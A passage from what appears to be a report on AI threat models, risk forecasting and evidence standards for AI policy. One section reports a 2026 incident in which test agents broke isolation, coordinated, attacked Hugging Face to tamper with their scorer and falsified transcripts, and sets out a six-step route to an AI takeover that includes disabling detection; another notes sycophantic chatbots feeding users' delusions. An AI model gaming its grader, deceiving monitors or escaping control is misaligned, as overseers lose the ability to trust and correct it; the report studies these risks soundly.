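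Carpenter and colleagues propose separating writers from underwriters, so that the underwriters are free to decide that even a vivid story about the end of the world has a probability close to zero. This works if the underwriters get more sceptical as the stories get more extreme, and if that scepticism is justified. Carpenter and colleagues assume the underwriters have this skill and do not explain where it would come from. Underwriters who gave every extreme story a tiny probability would prevent panics, but they would also dismiss a correct warning.

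### Asking experts for the final number

A quicker approach is to ask experts for the probability of the whole event instead of estimating each step. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey about AI and biological risk. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

The median expert thought there was a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, that would raise the chance from 3% to 14%. Even if every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, the increase would mean an average of 1,200 more deaths a year. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic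 DNA would together reduce the yearly risk to about 0.4%.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the virologists before 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in 2025. If the experts were right about everything else, 1.5% is the more relevant figure. However, they may also have been wrong about how much passing the test would matter. They answered before the laboratory trial with novices found no significant uplift, and nobody knows how many of them would still expect a fivefold increase.

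### The case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by citing past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's own judgment.

Past cases work well for estimating the probability of a car accident, where the choice of reference class might change the answer by 20%. For human extinction from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class is close enough to be useful, since animal extinctions provide no evidence about whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use the relation between size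 and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Analysts of AI risk have no comparable theory of technological progress or government.

Analysts are then left with judgment, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

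People usually decide which forecaster to trust by looking at past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this does not work for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If the events' probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a high number.

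The thought experiment is less damaging than it looks, because most of its events are not rare. If a forecaster gave a 1% probability to each of 300 separate events, about three should happen. If each event's true probability were one in a million, almost certainly none would. By the rule of three, seeing none in 300 is enough to cast serious doubt on the 1% estimate. However, this would show that the forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events in general, and the forecaster could still be right about AI.

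Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also strongest for extinction, which is its subject. Epidemics and cyberattacks have happened before, and some of the steps in an AI-assisted attack can be tested. The 0.3% in the biology survey is therefore easier to defend than the rise to 1.5%, and both are easier to defend than any figure for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom because of a number that nobody can justify to those people, but they don't object to private companies using forecasts of extinction.

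### What a rough model is good for

Risk modellers mostly defend their numbers as a way to compare options and find mistakes. Murray and colleagues point out that "AI will significantly increase the damage" is hard to prove wrong. If a model instead predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly statistics do not change, the modellers know to look for an error. This check works well for fraud or ransomware, which are frequent. For an event expected once in 50 years, it could take longer than a modeller's career.

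Putting numbers on each step also helps people find where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may discover that they disagree only about how many people would attempt the attack, and can then look for evidence on that. A modeller can vary one factor at a time to see which has the largest effect on the result, and spend the research budget on that factor.

A model can rank safeguards correctly even if its estimate of the total expected loss is badly wrong. If the model multiplies its factors, a safeguard that halves the chance of success halves the expected loss, whether there are ten attackers or 10,000. That makes it better than a safeguard that deters a tenth of the attackers, assuming that neither has side effects. This holds only within one scenario. To decide whether to spend money on pandemics or ransomware, a government needs to know roughly how large each risk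 is, which is what the models estimate worst.

Some modellers avoid exact figures for this reason. Wisakanto and colleagues put each scenario into broad bands that can span a factor of ten or more. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilities with fixed requirements to rule out the worst events.

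### Checking a model before the event

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods. The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe could not find an equivalent check for models of AI catastrophes. Nobody can show that such a model is accurate until some of the catastrophes it describes have happened, and the model is meant to help people prevent them. The experts did suggest ways to check parts of a model.

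One way to test a model built on expert estimates is to check whether its conclusions hold when the estimates change slightly. If the most important factor stays the same whichever experts supply the estimates, the model is stable. If a slightly different guess reverses the conclusion, the conclusion is unreliable. A stable model can still be wrong, for example if all the experts share a mistake.

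Experiments offer a better check. Before a trial like the one with novices in a laboratory, modellers could write down how much they expect AI to help at each step, then compare this with the results. The trial could show that one of the model's numbers was wrong, though it would not validate the estimate of how many people want to start a pandemic. Workshop participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions and the evidence for each, and to update the model when an important assumption fails, for example because a much more capable AI comes out. They were sceptical of adding more detail where data is poor, since it can make a guess look precise.

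Using several modelling approaches may be better than using one. If models built on different assumptions agree, modellers have some reason for confidence, and if they disagree, modellers can find out which assumption is responsible. But models that use the same benchmarks and the same few experts are not really independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence. Using AI to simulate experts makes this problem worse, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system being studied.

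The workshop also concluded that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A model covers only the scenarios someone has chosen, so the total leaves out the rest. Such an estimate can still help people compare safeguards, but a company could not use it to show that its AI is safe.

A model that covers only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk only if its estimates for those scenarios are not too high. A model that covers half of the real risk and overstates that half by a factor of three gives a total 50% above the truth. Adding more scenarios with equally exaggerated estimates would make the model more complete but its total less accurate.

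## How far such stories can be trusted

Experts who estimate the probability of an imagined event usually have a story about it in mind, and that story can distort their estimate. Psychologists have found two such errors, which push estimates in opposite directions. Past predictions offer a separate check, because some of the predicted harms have since had time to happen.

### How detail misleads

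The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 and published the results the next year. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average (geometric mean) was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year, and their average was 0.47%.

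The second figure should have been lower, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Instead, the forecasters gave the longer story more than three times the probability. This is the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody could compare them.

The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it supplied a cause. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to estimate how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the whole story. Another of their experiments supports this. When asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the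 question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%.

Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked how likely various outcomes were. One group's list included "killed one of his employees", while another's said he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. On average, the group given the motive ranked the killing as more likely. Adding causes and motives to a scenario therefore makes it easier to check but also makes it seem more probable, even though each addition makes it less probable.

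Analysts can reduce the error by asking for counts, such as how many of 1,000 possible versions of next year include the event. People make the mistake much less often when they count cases than when they judge a single probability.

### Ten unlikely routes

Suppose a plot has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, but the plot sounds likely to work because each step probably will.

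Suppose a harm could come about by any of ten independent routes, each with a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of them leads to the harm is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. An analyst who considered the routes one at a time might dismiss them all.

People tend to overestimate the probability of outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. Tversky and Kahneman warn that anyone who uses scenarios to judge probability will judge the first kind of outcome more likely than the second, even when the two are equally probable.

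People are more likely to overestimate than underestimate the probability of one detailed story with a particular attacker, method and target, such as the Norland coup. Underestimating is more likely when the question is broad, such as whether any small group will seize any country with AI's help by 2050, and the analyst answers it by looking for a single convincing story. Defenders can also underestimate their risk this way. If a bank has ten ways in and each is 97% secure, the chance that at least one fails is about one in four.

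The two errors can occur in one analysis. Each of the ten routes could be a chain of six steps, each with a 56% chance, which gives the 3%. Someone absorbed in one of these chains might put its probability at 20% and forget the other nine. Their estimate for the harm would be close to the truth, but only because the two errors happened to offset each other.

The 26% for the ten routes also assumes that they are independent. If they all needed the same scarce material, so that they succeeded or failed together, the total would be 3%. If no two could happen together, it would be 30%.

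Forecasters who distrust stories can start from reference classes instead, as Steinhardt does in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He thinks most stories are "far too specific to be probable". He also thinks stories are too simple, because they tend to have short chains of causes while real disasters have many causes at once.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Businesses and governments often use scenarios to correct overconfidence, hoping that a manager who imagines several futures will be less sure of the expected one. Philip Tetlock tested this by asking political experts to imagine different futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Only one of the possible outcomes could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to 100%. Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' totals were roughly 100% before the exercise, but that the average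 expert's total for Canada was 158% afterwards.

Dividing every figure by 1.58 would correct the total, and would lower an expert's 30% estimate for a break-up to 19%. It would not reliably correct the individual estimates, because the exercise inflated some outcomes more than others. In a review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* that has the same title as the book, LeCompte explains that the inflation was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and that more detail made it worse. Most AI threat models describe change in a lot of detail.

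The effect was also larger for experts than for well-informed amateurs, and for "foxes" than for "hedgehogs". Tetlock calls people foxes if they draw on many ideas and question their own, and hedgehogs if they rely on one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better, but in this exercise the hedgehogs' readiness to dismiss odd possibilities protected them. When Tetlock pointed out that participants' totals were impossible, hedgehogs mostly returned to their original estimates, while foxes kept some of what the scenarios had suggested.

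Econlib concludes that the exercise made forecasts less accurate, because experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen. LeCompte calls the evidence for this limited, which seems fairer. The exercise covered only two subjects, and the fact that Canada did not break up does not prove that a breakup was unlikely.

A later and much larger experiment, with Tetlock among the researchers, suggests the opposite. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then forecast world events for the rest of the tournament's first year, and the researchers scored them on the 85 questions settled by then. Scenario training made forecasts more accurate than no training, but probability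 training, which taught people to use reference classes and average several estimates, helped more.

The gains were modest. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score, people who worked alone scored 0.44 in a question's first week without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. Besides telling people to imagine futures, the scenario course warned them against overpredicting change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the two mistakes that Tetlock's experts had made. Scenarios may therefore be safe to use when someone checks the arithmetic afterwards. But the questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, so the experiment cannot show whether the same training helps with events decades away.

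### Scoring a 2018 report

In February 2018, 26 researchers, including Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018). This unusually broad set of threat models lists 19 ways people might do harm with AI technologies that existed at the time or were plausible within five years. The table compares each with the closest known case up to late 2026. "Happened" means at least one real case fits the description well.

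| Scenario from 2018 | Closest known case | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored scam messages, and eventually impersonation on video calls | An employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues (2024) | Happened |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | A Google AI agent found an unknown flaw in the database SQLite (2024), but criminal use is hard to trace | Partly |
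| More automated hacking | Anthropic said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had Claude do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations (2025) | Happened |
| Bots that imitate people to overload a website | AI companies' own data-gathering programs have overloaded sites, but not as an attack | No clear case |
| AI for criminals' routine tasks, such as talking to ransom victims | A ransomware group offered its members a negotiating chatbot (2025) | Happened |
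| AI to choose victims and judge what they will pay | An extortionist used Claude to help choose targets and set ransom demands (2025) | Happened |
| Poisoned training data and other attacks on AI models | Pro-Russian websites seem to have mass-produced articles for chatbots to pick up | Partly |
| Copying a company's model by sending it questions | OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on its models' answers (2025) | Partly |
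| Terrorist use of commercial AI systems, such as drones or driverless cars | A man who blew up a truck in Las Vegas had asked ChatGPT about explosives (2025) | Partly |
| Weapons that replace skill, such as self-aiming rifles | None known | No clear case |
| One person attacking with many autonomous drones | None known | No clear case |
| Swarms of cooperating robots | Ukraine's army has used small groups of drones that coordinate with one another | Partly |
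| Attackers far from the scene | Israel reportedly killed an Iranian nuclear scientist with a remote-controlled gun that used AI (2020) | Happened |
| Automated state surveillance to suppress dissent | A police system in Xinjiang, China, flagged over 24,000 people in one week (2017) | Happened |
| Realistic fake videos of leaders | A fake President Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to surrender (2022) | Happened |
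| Disinformation personalised for voters in swing districts | None known to have worked | No clear case |
| AI to find influential people to target | Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy describe profiles of American politicians (2025) | Partly |
| Floods of false or distracting content | Over a thousand AI-written news sites exist, most of them apparently built to earn advertising money | Partly |
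| Manipulating what platforms show people | Coordinated TikTok accounts promoted a candidate in Romania, and a court annulled the vote (2024) | Partly |

Seven of the 19 scenarios happened, eight partly happened and four have no clear case. This is a good result, but the scoring is generous. A scenario counts as "Happened" after a single case, however little damage it did, and none of the fraud or hacking cases comes close to $1 billion in losses. Brundage and colleagues also gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they expected more or fewer than seven. They said the scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and that some were already occurring in a limited form.

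The surveillance scenario was closer to reality than outsiders knew. It comes with a short story about a man called Avinash, who complains online about his government, buys materials for a protest and is arrested because a prediction system has flagged him. In Xinjiang, over 15,000 of the people flagged in one week of June 2017 were sent to detention camps. That week was eight months before the story was published, and the public learned the figure from documents leaked in 2019.

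The list was most accurate on digital attacks, where four of the eight scenarios happened. Only one of the five physical scenarios did, and a government was responsible. Brundage and colleagues had worried especially about small groups and individuals with unusual aims, but armies have done the most to develop autonomous weapons. The man in Las Vegas fits the type of actor they had in mind, but he used a general-purpose chatbot to look up information and drove the truck there himself.

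Timing was harder to foresee. Criminals had already imitated an executive's voice to steal about $240,000 from a British energy company in 2019, but the clearest cases of the three other digital scenarios that happened are from 2025, two years after the five-year window closed. In a 2017 survey of attendees at Black Hat, a large security conference, 62% thought hackers would use AI for attacks within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case when they wrote, though they noted that such attacks would be hard to distinguish from human work or simple automation.

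*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was also wrong about much of the detail. It predicted that hackers would rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and on neural networks that guide automated searches for flaws. The cases from 2025 used large language models, which barely existed in 2018. In another of the paper's stories, ransomware infects hundreds of millions of devices and tens of millions of people pay €300 each. Nothing like this has happened. In a third, a bomb hidden in a cleaning robot kills a finance minister, which has not happened either.

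The personalised disinformation scenario may have failed for a more basic reason. It assumed that personalised messages would be much more persuasive than general ones, and that assumption seems weak. In a British experiment with about 77,000 people, published in 2025, chatbots changed people's political views, but tailoring the arguments to the individual added very little.

### Ozone loss in an unexpected place

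The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. They reasoned that the gases were stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had measured any such loss, and the argument rested entirely on laboratory chemistry and the amount of CFCs that factories were producing.

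Estimates of the eventual damage then changed considerably as chemists revised their reaction rates. The US National Academy of Sciences put the long-run worldwide ozone loss at about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979 and 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985 three British scientists, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the 1960s.

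Models had predicted a slow loss of ozone, greatest at around 40 kilometres up. The hole was much lower, appeared every spring and covered Antarctica. Researchers soon found that in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the surface of their particles turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone quickly once sunlight returns. The models had included only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, and scientists later confirmed the slower loss higher up, but their account had left out the cloud reactions that made the damage far worse over Antarctica.

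The British station found the hole because it had been measuring ozone since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but its software flagged them as possible errors because they were far below the expected range. A threat model can therefore make a harm harder to notice if it leads people to look only where they expect the harm to be.

### Deepfakes and the 2024 elections

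More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected fake AI videos and recordings (*deepfakes*) to affect the results. In January the World Economic Forum, which surveys experts and executives, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. That month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary.

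Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that any of them changed a result. Narayanan and Kapoor found that half of 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world were not meant to deceive anyone. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

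These studies mostly measured how many fakes there were and how they spread, so they cannot rule out a small effect. A fake that changed one vote in 1,000 could decide a very close election without any survey detecting it. But the warnings were about larger effects.

The prediction was right that almost anyone would be able to make a convincing fake, but wrong that seeing one would change how people vote. People who share political falsehoods mostly share those they already want to believe, and there were always plenty of these. In Romania, where a court did annul an election, the evidence concerned coordinated accounts and paid promotion more than deepfakes. The ozone prediction was easier to get right because it depended on how chlorine behaves rather than on people's political opinions.

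### An attack nobody ordered

Everything on the 2018 list requires someone who wants to cause harm, because Brundage and colleagues left out accidents and AI systems that act on their own. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the kind they excluded. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 took part in the attack, though nobody had told them to do either.

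Theorists had predicted parts of this incident. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources and resist interference. In 2016 Amodei and others described *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. Both ideas fit the incident, in which agents put great effort into cheating on a set of problems they were supposed to solve.

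Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside researchers who investigated the incident, had studied such risks for years and was still surprised. She had expected a few agents to break out separately and perhaps leave one another an occasional note, but there were over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She had also assumed that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, but they already had a general method for getting those. Most were looking for information about the automatic scorer, which they thought would check how they had reached their answers. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the security footage to replace it.

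She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own task to find out something useful to the group, and that agents pressured one another to do so. Another surprise was that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show one action while it carried out another. These were mostly small and fairly obvious trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but they could also have fooled people reading the transcripts.

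The incident differs from the best-known stories about rogue AI, in which a single brilliant system hides its intentions from people until it is ready to act. These agents worked in a large group, made little effort to hide from human investigators, and were trying to do well on a test. Excessive persistence at the task could explain all of this, including the messages and concealment, even if the agents had no lasting aims of their own. A theory that predicts concealment in general does not settle whether they had such aims.

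The investigation had limits too. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week in July, although the company had noticed signs of unexpected behaviour as early as May. They had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read it, and one of those agents had taken part in the attack. They do not think that agent deceived them, but Axios reports that they cannot confirm this.

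Cotra has also made a prediction that can soon be checked. In late August 2026 she wrote that the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She thinks this could plausibly grow into a takeover, which would take six steps. The agents would have to set up the deployment, disable the systems meant to detect it, keep receiving computing power, win over newer models, and gain control of the company as it delegated more work to them, all while governments came to depend on the same systems. At 80% each, the chance of completing all six would again be 26%, and 80% looks high for several of them. But this is only one route to a takeover, and rejecting it does not show that the others are unlikely.

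### A harm with no attacker

Few early threat models included ordinary people who became delusional, or more suicidal, after long conversations with a chatbot that kept agreeing with them. By 2025 bereaved families had sued, and psychiatrists were describing patients whose delusions had grown during such conversations. That April, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model too flattering. In October the company estimated that about 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of them would have had these symptoms anyway, so the figure does not measure how much harm chatbots caused.

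Brundage and colleagues foresaw that convincing chatbots might win people's trust through longer conversations. But they were looking for malicious uses, so they imagined a criminal exploiting that trust. It turned out that chatbots could also do harm by winning people's trust when no criminal was involved, partly because companies had trained the chatbots to give answers that users liked.

Some people anticipated this. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was disturbed by how readily people confided in ELIZA, his very simple chatbot. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Their warnings had little influence on the main lists of AI dangers, which mostly covered harms caused by an attacker or by a system that failed at its task, rather than by a chatbot that pleases its users.

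### How much a few cases can show

In most of these cases, people were right about what the technology would make possible and which way the danger would move, but wrong about when, where and through whom the harm would come. This pattern plausibly extends beyond these cases, because a mechanism often depends on a few stable facts, such as how chlorine reacts or what fraudsters want. The date and place of the harm depend on many things that have little to do with the mechanism, such as which company releases a product first. The least reliable parts of the predicted mechanisms were assumptions about how people would react, as with the election deepfakes.

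A threat model is a better guide to what to prepare for and measure than to when the harm will happen. Precursors may also appear in places the threat model does not cover.

But the sample is tiny. The 19 scenarios come from one group of researchers and overlap heavily, so the arrival of capable language models alone accounts for several of the successes. This report includes the other cases because they are well known, and people remember predictions that came true or failed spectacularly. Many threat models were probably wrong and then forgotten. Even a famous one can get the direction of change wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but crop yields grew faster than the population.

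If someone picked four old threat models at random and all four had the mechanism right, the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. Nobody picked these cases at random, so they are even weaker evidence that such models are reliable.

These stories also involve harms unlike the ones that matter most here. Predictions about fraud and fake videos can already be checked because such harms are frequent and mostly small, while predictions about AI-assisted pandemics and coups remain unresolved. Researchers could build a fairer sample if they published their threat models with dates and probabilities, and someone later scored them all, including the unremarkable ones.

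## Acting before there is a record

A government can believe a threat model and still not know when to act on it. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu that scientists thought was related to the 1918 virus. By the end of the year the United States had vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine probably gave about one in 100,000 recipients Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

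Early action against CFCs turned out much better. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used them, seven years before British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole. In both cases officials had a plausible mechanism and acted before the harm appeared.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for AI as an *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. If governments act too early, they may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, which may then become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), adds that if capabilities advance suddenly, waiting could make it impossible to reduce a risk.

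### The case for a high standard of evidence

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, set out one answer while California was debating SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on AI developers. The governor vetoed it a few days later. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks and of how to reduce them.
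2. That understanding is still very limited, and researchers disagree about which risks matter and when they will materialise.
3. Major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good.
4. Therefore, if governments want "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard.

The conclusion depends on what "highly committal" means, which the paper does not define. Presumably the term covers a ban on a type of model but not a duty to report accidents. The third step is also incomplete, because doing nothing may also cause more harm than good. Justifying a high standard for action alone would require showing that mistaken laws are usually worse or harder to undo than mistaken delays. That is plausible for a harm that builds up slowly, but much less so for a pandemic.

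### The case for rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues start from where the evidence comes from:

1. The available evidence is a biased sample of harms. Researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before and are simple to measure, and companies choose what to disclose.
2. A government that acts only on this evidence will therefore neglect some risks systematically.
3. Some rules produce evidence and cost little.
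4. Therefore, a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt those rules.

Testers can easily spot a language model that insults an ethnic group, and developers can train it to stop. The same model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, which is harder to detect. A regulator who looked only at tests for insults would conclude that the problem of bias was mostly solved.

Casper and colleagues add that much AI research is done or funded by companies that regulation would affect. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which spent decades calling for more research. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They also complain that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 paper had industry ties that it did not list. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the argument for a high standard should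 be judged on its premises, regardless of who makes it.

The argument's fourth step depends on the difference between *substantive regulation*, which restricts what developers may build or how people may use it, and *process regulation*, which makes developers document, test and report what they do. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason not to postpone process regulation, and they list 15 examples of such rules, including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

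### How far the two sides disagree

A defender of the high standard of evidence can reply that a biased record does not show what is missing from it. Some suspected harms that nobody has measured do not exist, so a gap in the evidence cannot justify a ban. Process rules also cost money, and governments may later use the information they produce to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do much of what the process rules would require, and that stricter rules would follow only if legislators concluded from the new information that they were needed.

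They also find the 2024 paper's recommendations too vague. For example, its first milestone is a classification of AI risks, but researchers had already published a large one. Vague milestones are easy to postpone because nobody can tell when they have been met.

There is little disagreement about process rules, however. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call for more transparency, reports of harm after release and possibly a register of capable models. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani discusses a later paper by 20 scholars and acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. He says policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not stop governments from acting. Arvind Narayanan helped write both papers, and he and Kapoor also support what they call "evidence-seeking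 policies".

Some disagreement remains over details. Several laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and Bommasani and colleagues object that no solid evidence supports the chosen thresholds. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but they think it is good enough for deciding who has to register. If the threshold is wrong, a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. The harder dispute is about substantive rules, where it helps to ask how likely a harm must be to justify a costly measure.

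### The break-even calculation

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and halves the chance of a $200 billion loss. If the chance of the loss is p, the measure saves 0.5 × p × $200 billion on average, or $100 billion × p. This exceeds the cost when p is above 1%. In general, a measure that costs C and cuts the chance of a loss L by a fraction r pays for itself when

p > C/(rL)

A government does not need to know p to use this formula. It only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even point. If the estimates ran from 2% to 20%, they would differ by a factor of ten and all support the measure. The decision is harder if they range from 0.01% to 10%:

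| Chance of the loss | Average saving | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10 million | $990 million worse off |
| 0.1% | $100 million | $900 million worse off |
| 1% | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| 10% | $10 billion | $9 billion better off |

The geometric mean of the lowest and highest estimates is about 0.3%, too low to justify the measure, but their ordinary average is about 5%, which is easily high enough. A government that wants to minimise average losses should use the ordinary average, weighted by how much it trusts each estimate. If it considers only the two extremes, it should pay for the measure if it thinks the 10% estimate has more than about a one in ten chance of being right.

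The same numbers can be used to estimate how much evidence is worth. Suppose the government gives the high estimate only a 5% chance of being right, so it would not pay for the measure. A study that settled the question would have a 5% chance of showing that the measure is worth $9 billion, so the study is worth up to $450 million. If the government thought the two estimates equally likely, it would pay for the measure without the study, but the study would still be worth about $495 million because it might show that the spending was unnecessary. No real study is this conclusive, but even a much weaker one could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

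Waiting a year for the study also gives up a tenth of the measure's benefit, if the risk is spread evenly over ten years. For the government that thinks the estimates equally likely, this loss cancels out almost all of the study's value, so acting at once is about as good as waiting. The sceptical government should still wait, since the study is worth about $400 million to it even with the delay. Two governments can therefore agree on all the facts about an AI risk, differ only in how much they trust the high estimate, and reasonably disagree about whether to act first or study first.

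r is often as uncertain as p. If the measure cut the risk by 5% instead of half, the break-even chance would rise to 10%, the top of the range. If the measure addressed the wrong mechanism, r would be zero and the measure would not be justified however likely the harm was. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even the direction of a policy's effect can be unclear. For instance, if a licensing rule left only two or three companies able to build advanced AI, fewer people could misuse it, but a single flaw could affect almost everyone who relied on those companies' models.

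### Could any imagined disaster justify spending?

Someone could abuse the formula by inventing a worse disaster. If the loss were $200 trillion instead of $200 billion, the break-even probability would fall from 1% to 0.001%. Nobody can show that the probability of an unprecedented event is below 0.001%, so anyone who imagines a large enough loss could seemingly justify spending on anything. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return.

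The r in the formula is part of the answer, because it requires the storyteller to name a measure that would make the disaster less likely, and for most invented disasters nobody knows one. The measure must also do more good than other uses of the money. A government that spent $1 billion on each of 1,000 imagined disasters would spend $1 trillion, so it has to rank these measures against one another and against spending on hospitals and schools.

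Governments can also refuse to consider a disaster scenario, however large the predicted loss, until someone describes testable steps leading to it and says what evidence would refute it. The AI-assisted pandemic scenario meets this standard. Researchers have tried some of its steps in a laboratory, and evidence that novices could not complete one of them, even with much better AI, would count against the scenario.

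These conditions exclude most frivolous cases, but they do not solve the problem for human extinction. Some people count everyone who might ever live as part of the loss, which makes it so large that almost any probability above zero would justify almost any cost. A government cannot use the formula to decide how small a probability it may ignore, or whether to count people who may never exist.

### Four ways to act

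Governments and companies have tried or proposed several policies that do not require them to first settle how likely a harm is. The policies differ in what triggers them and in what people lose if the threat model is wrong.

| Policy | What triggers it | Cost if the threat model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing duties | The size of a model or company, without any evidence of harm | Staff time, and perhaps false reassurance |
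| If-then commitments | A test result that crosses a line set in advance | Little before the line is crossed, then unnecessary safeguards or delay |
| General resilience | A known weakness, such as poor monitoring of disease | Low if the measure also helps against other disasters |
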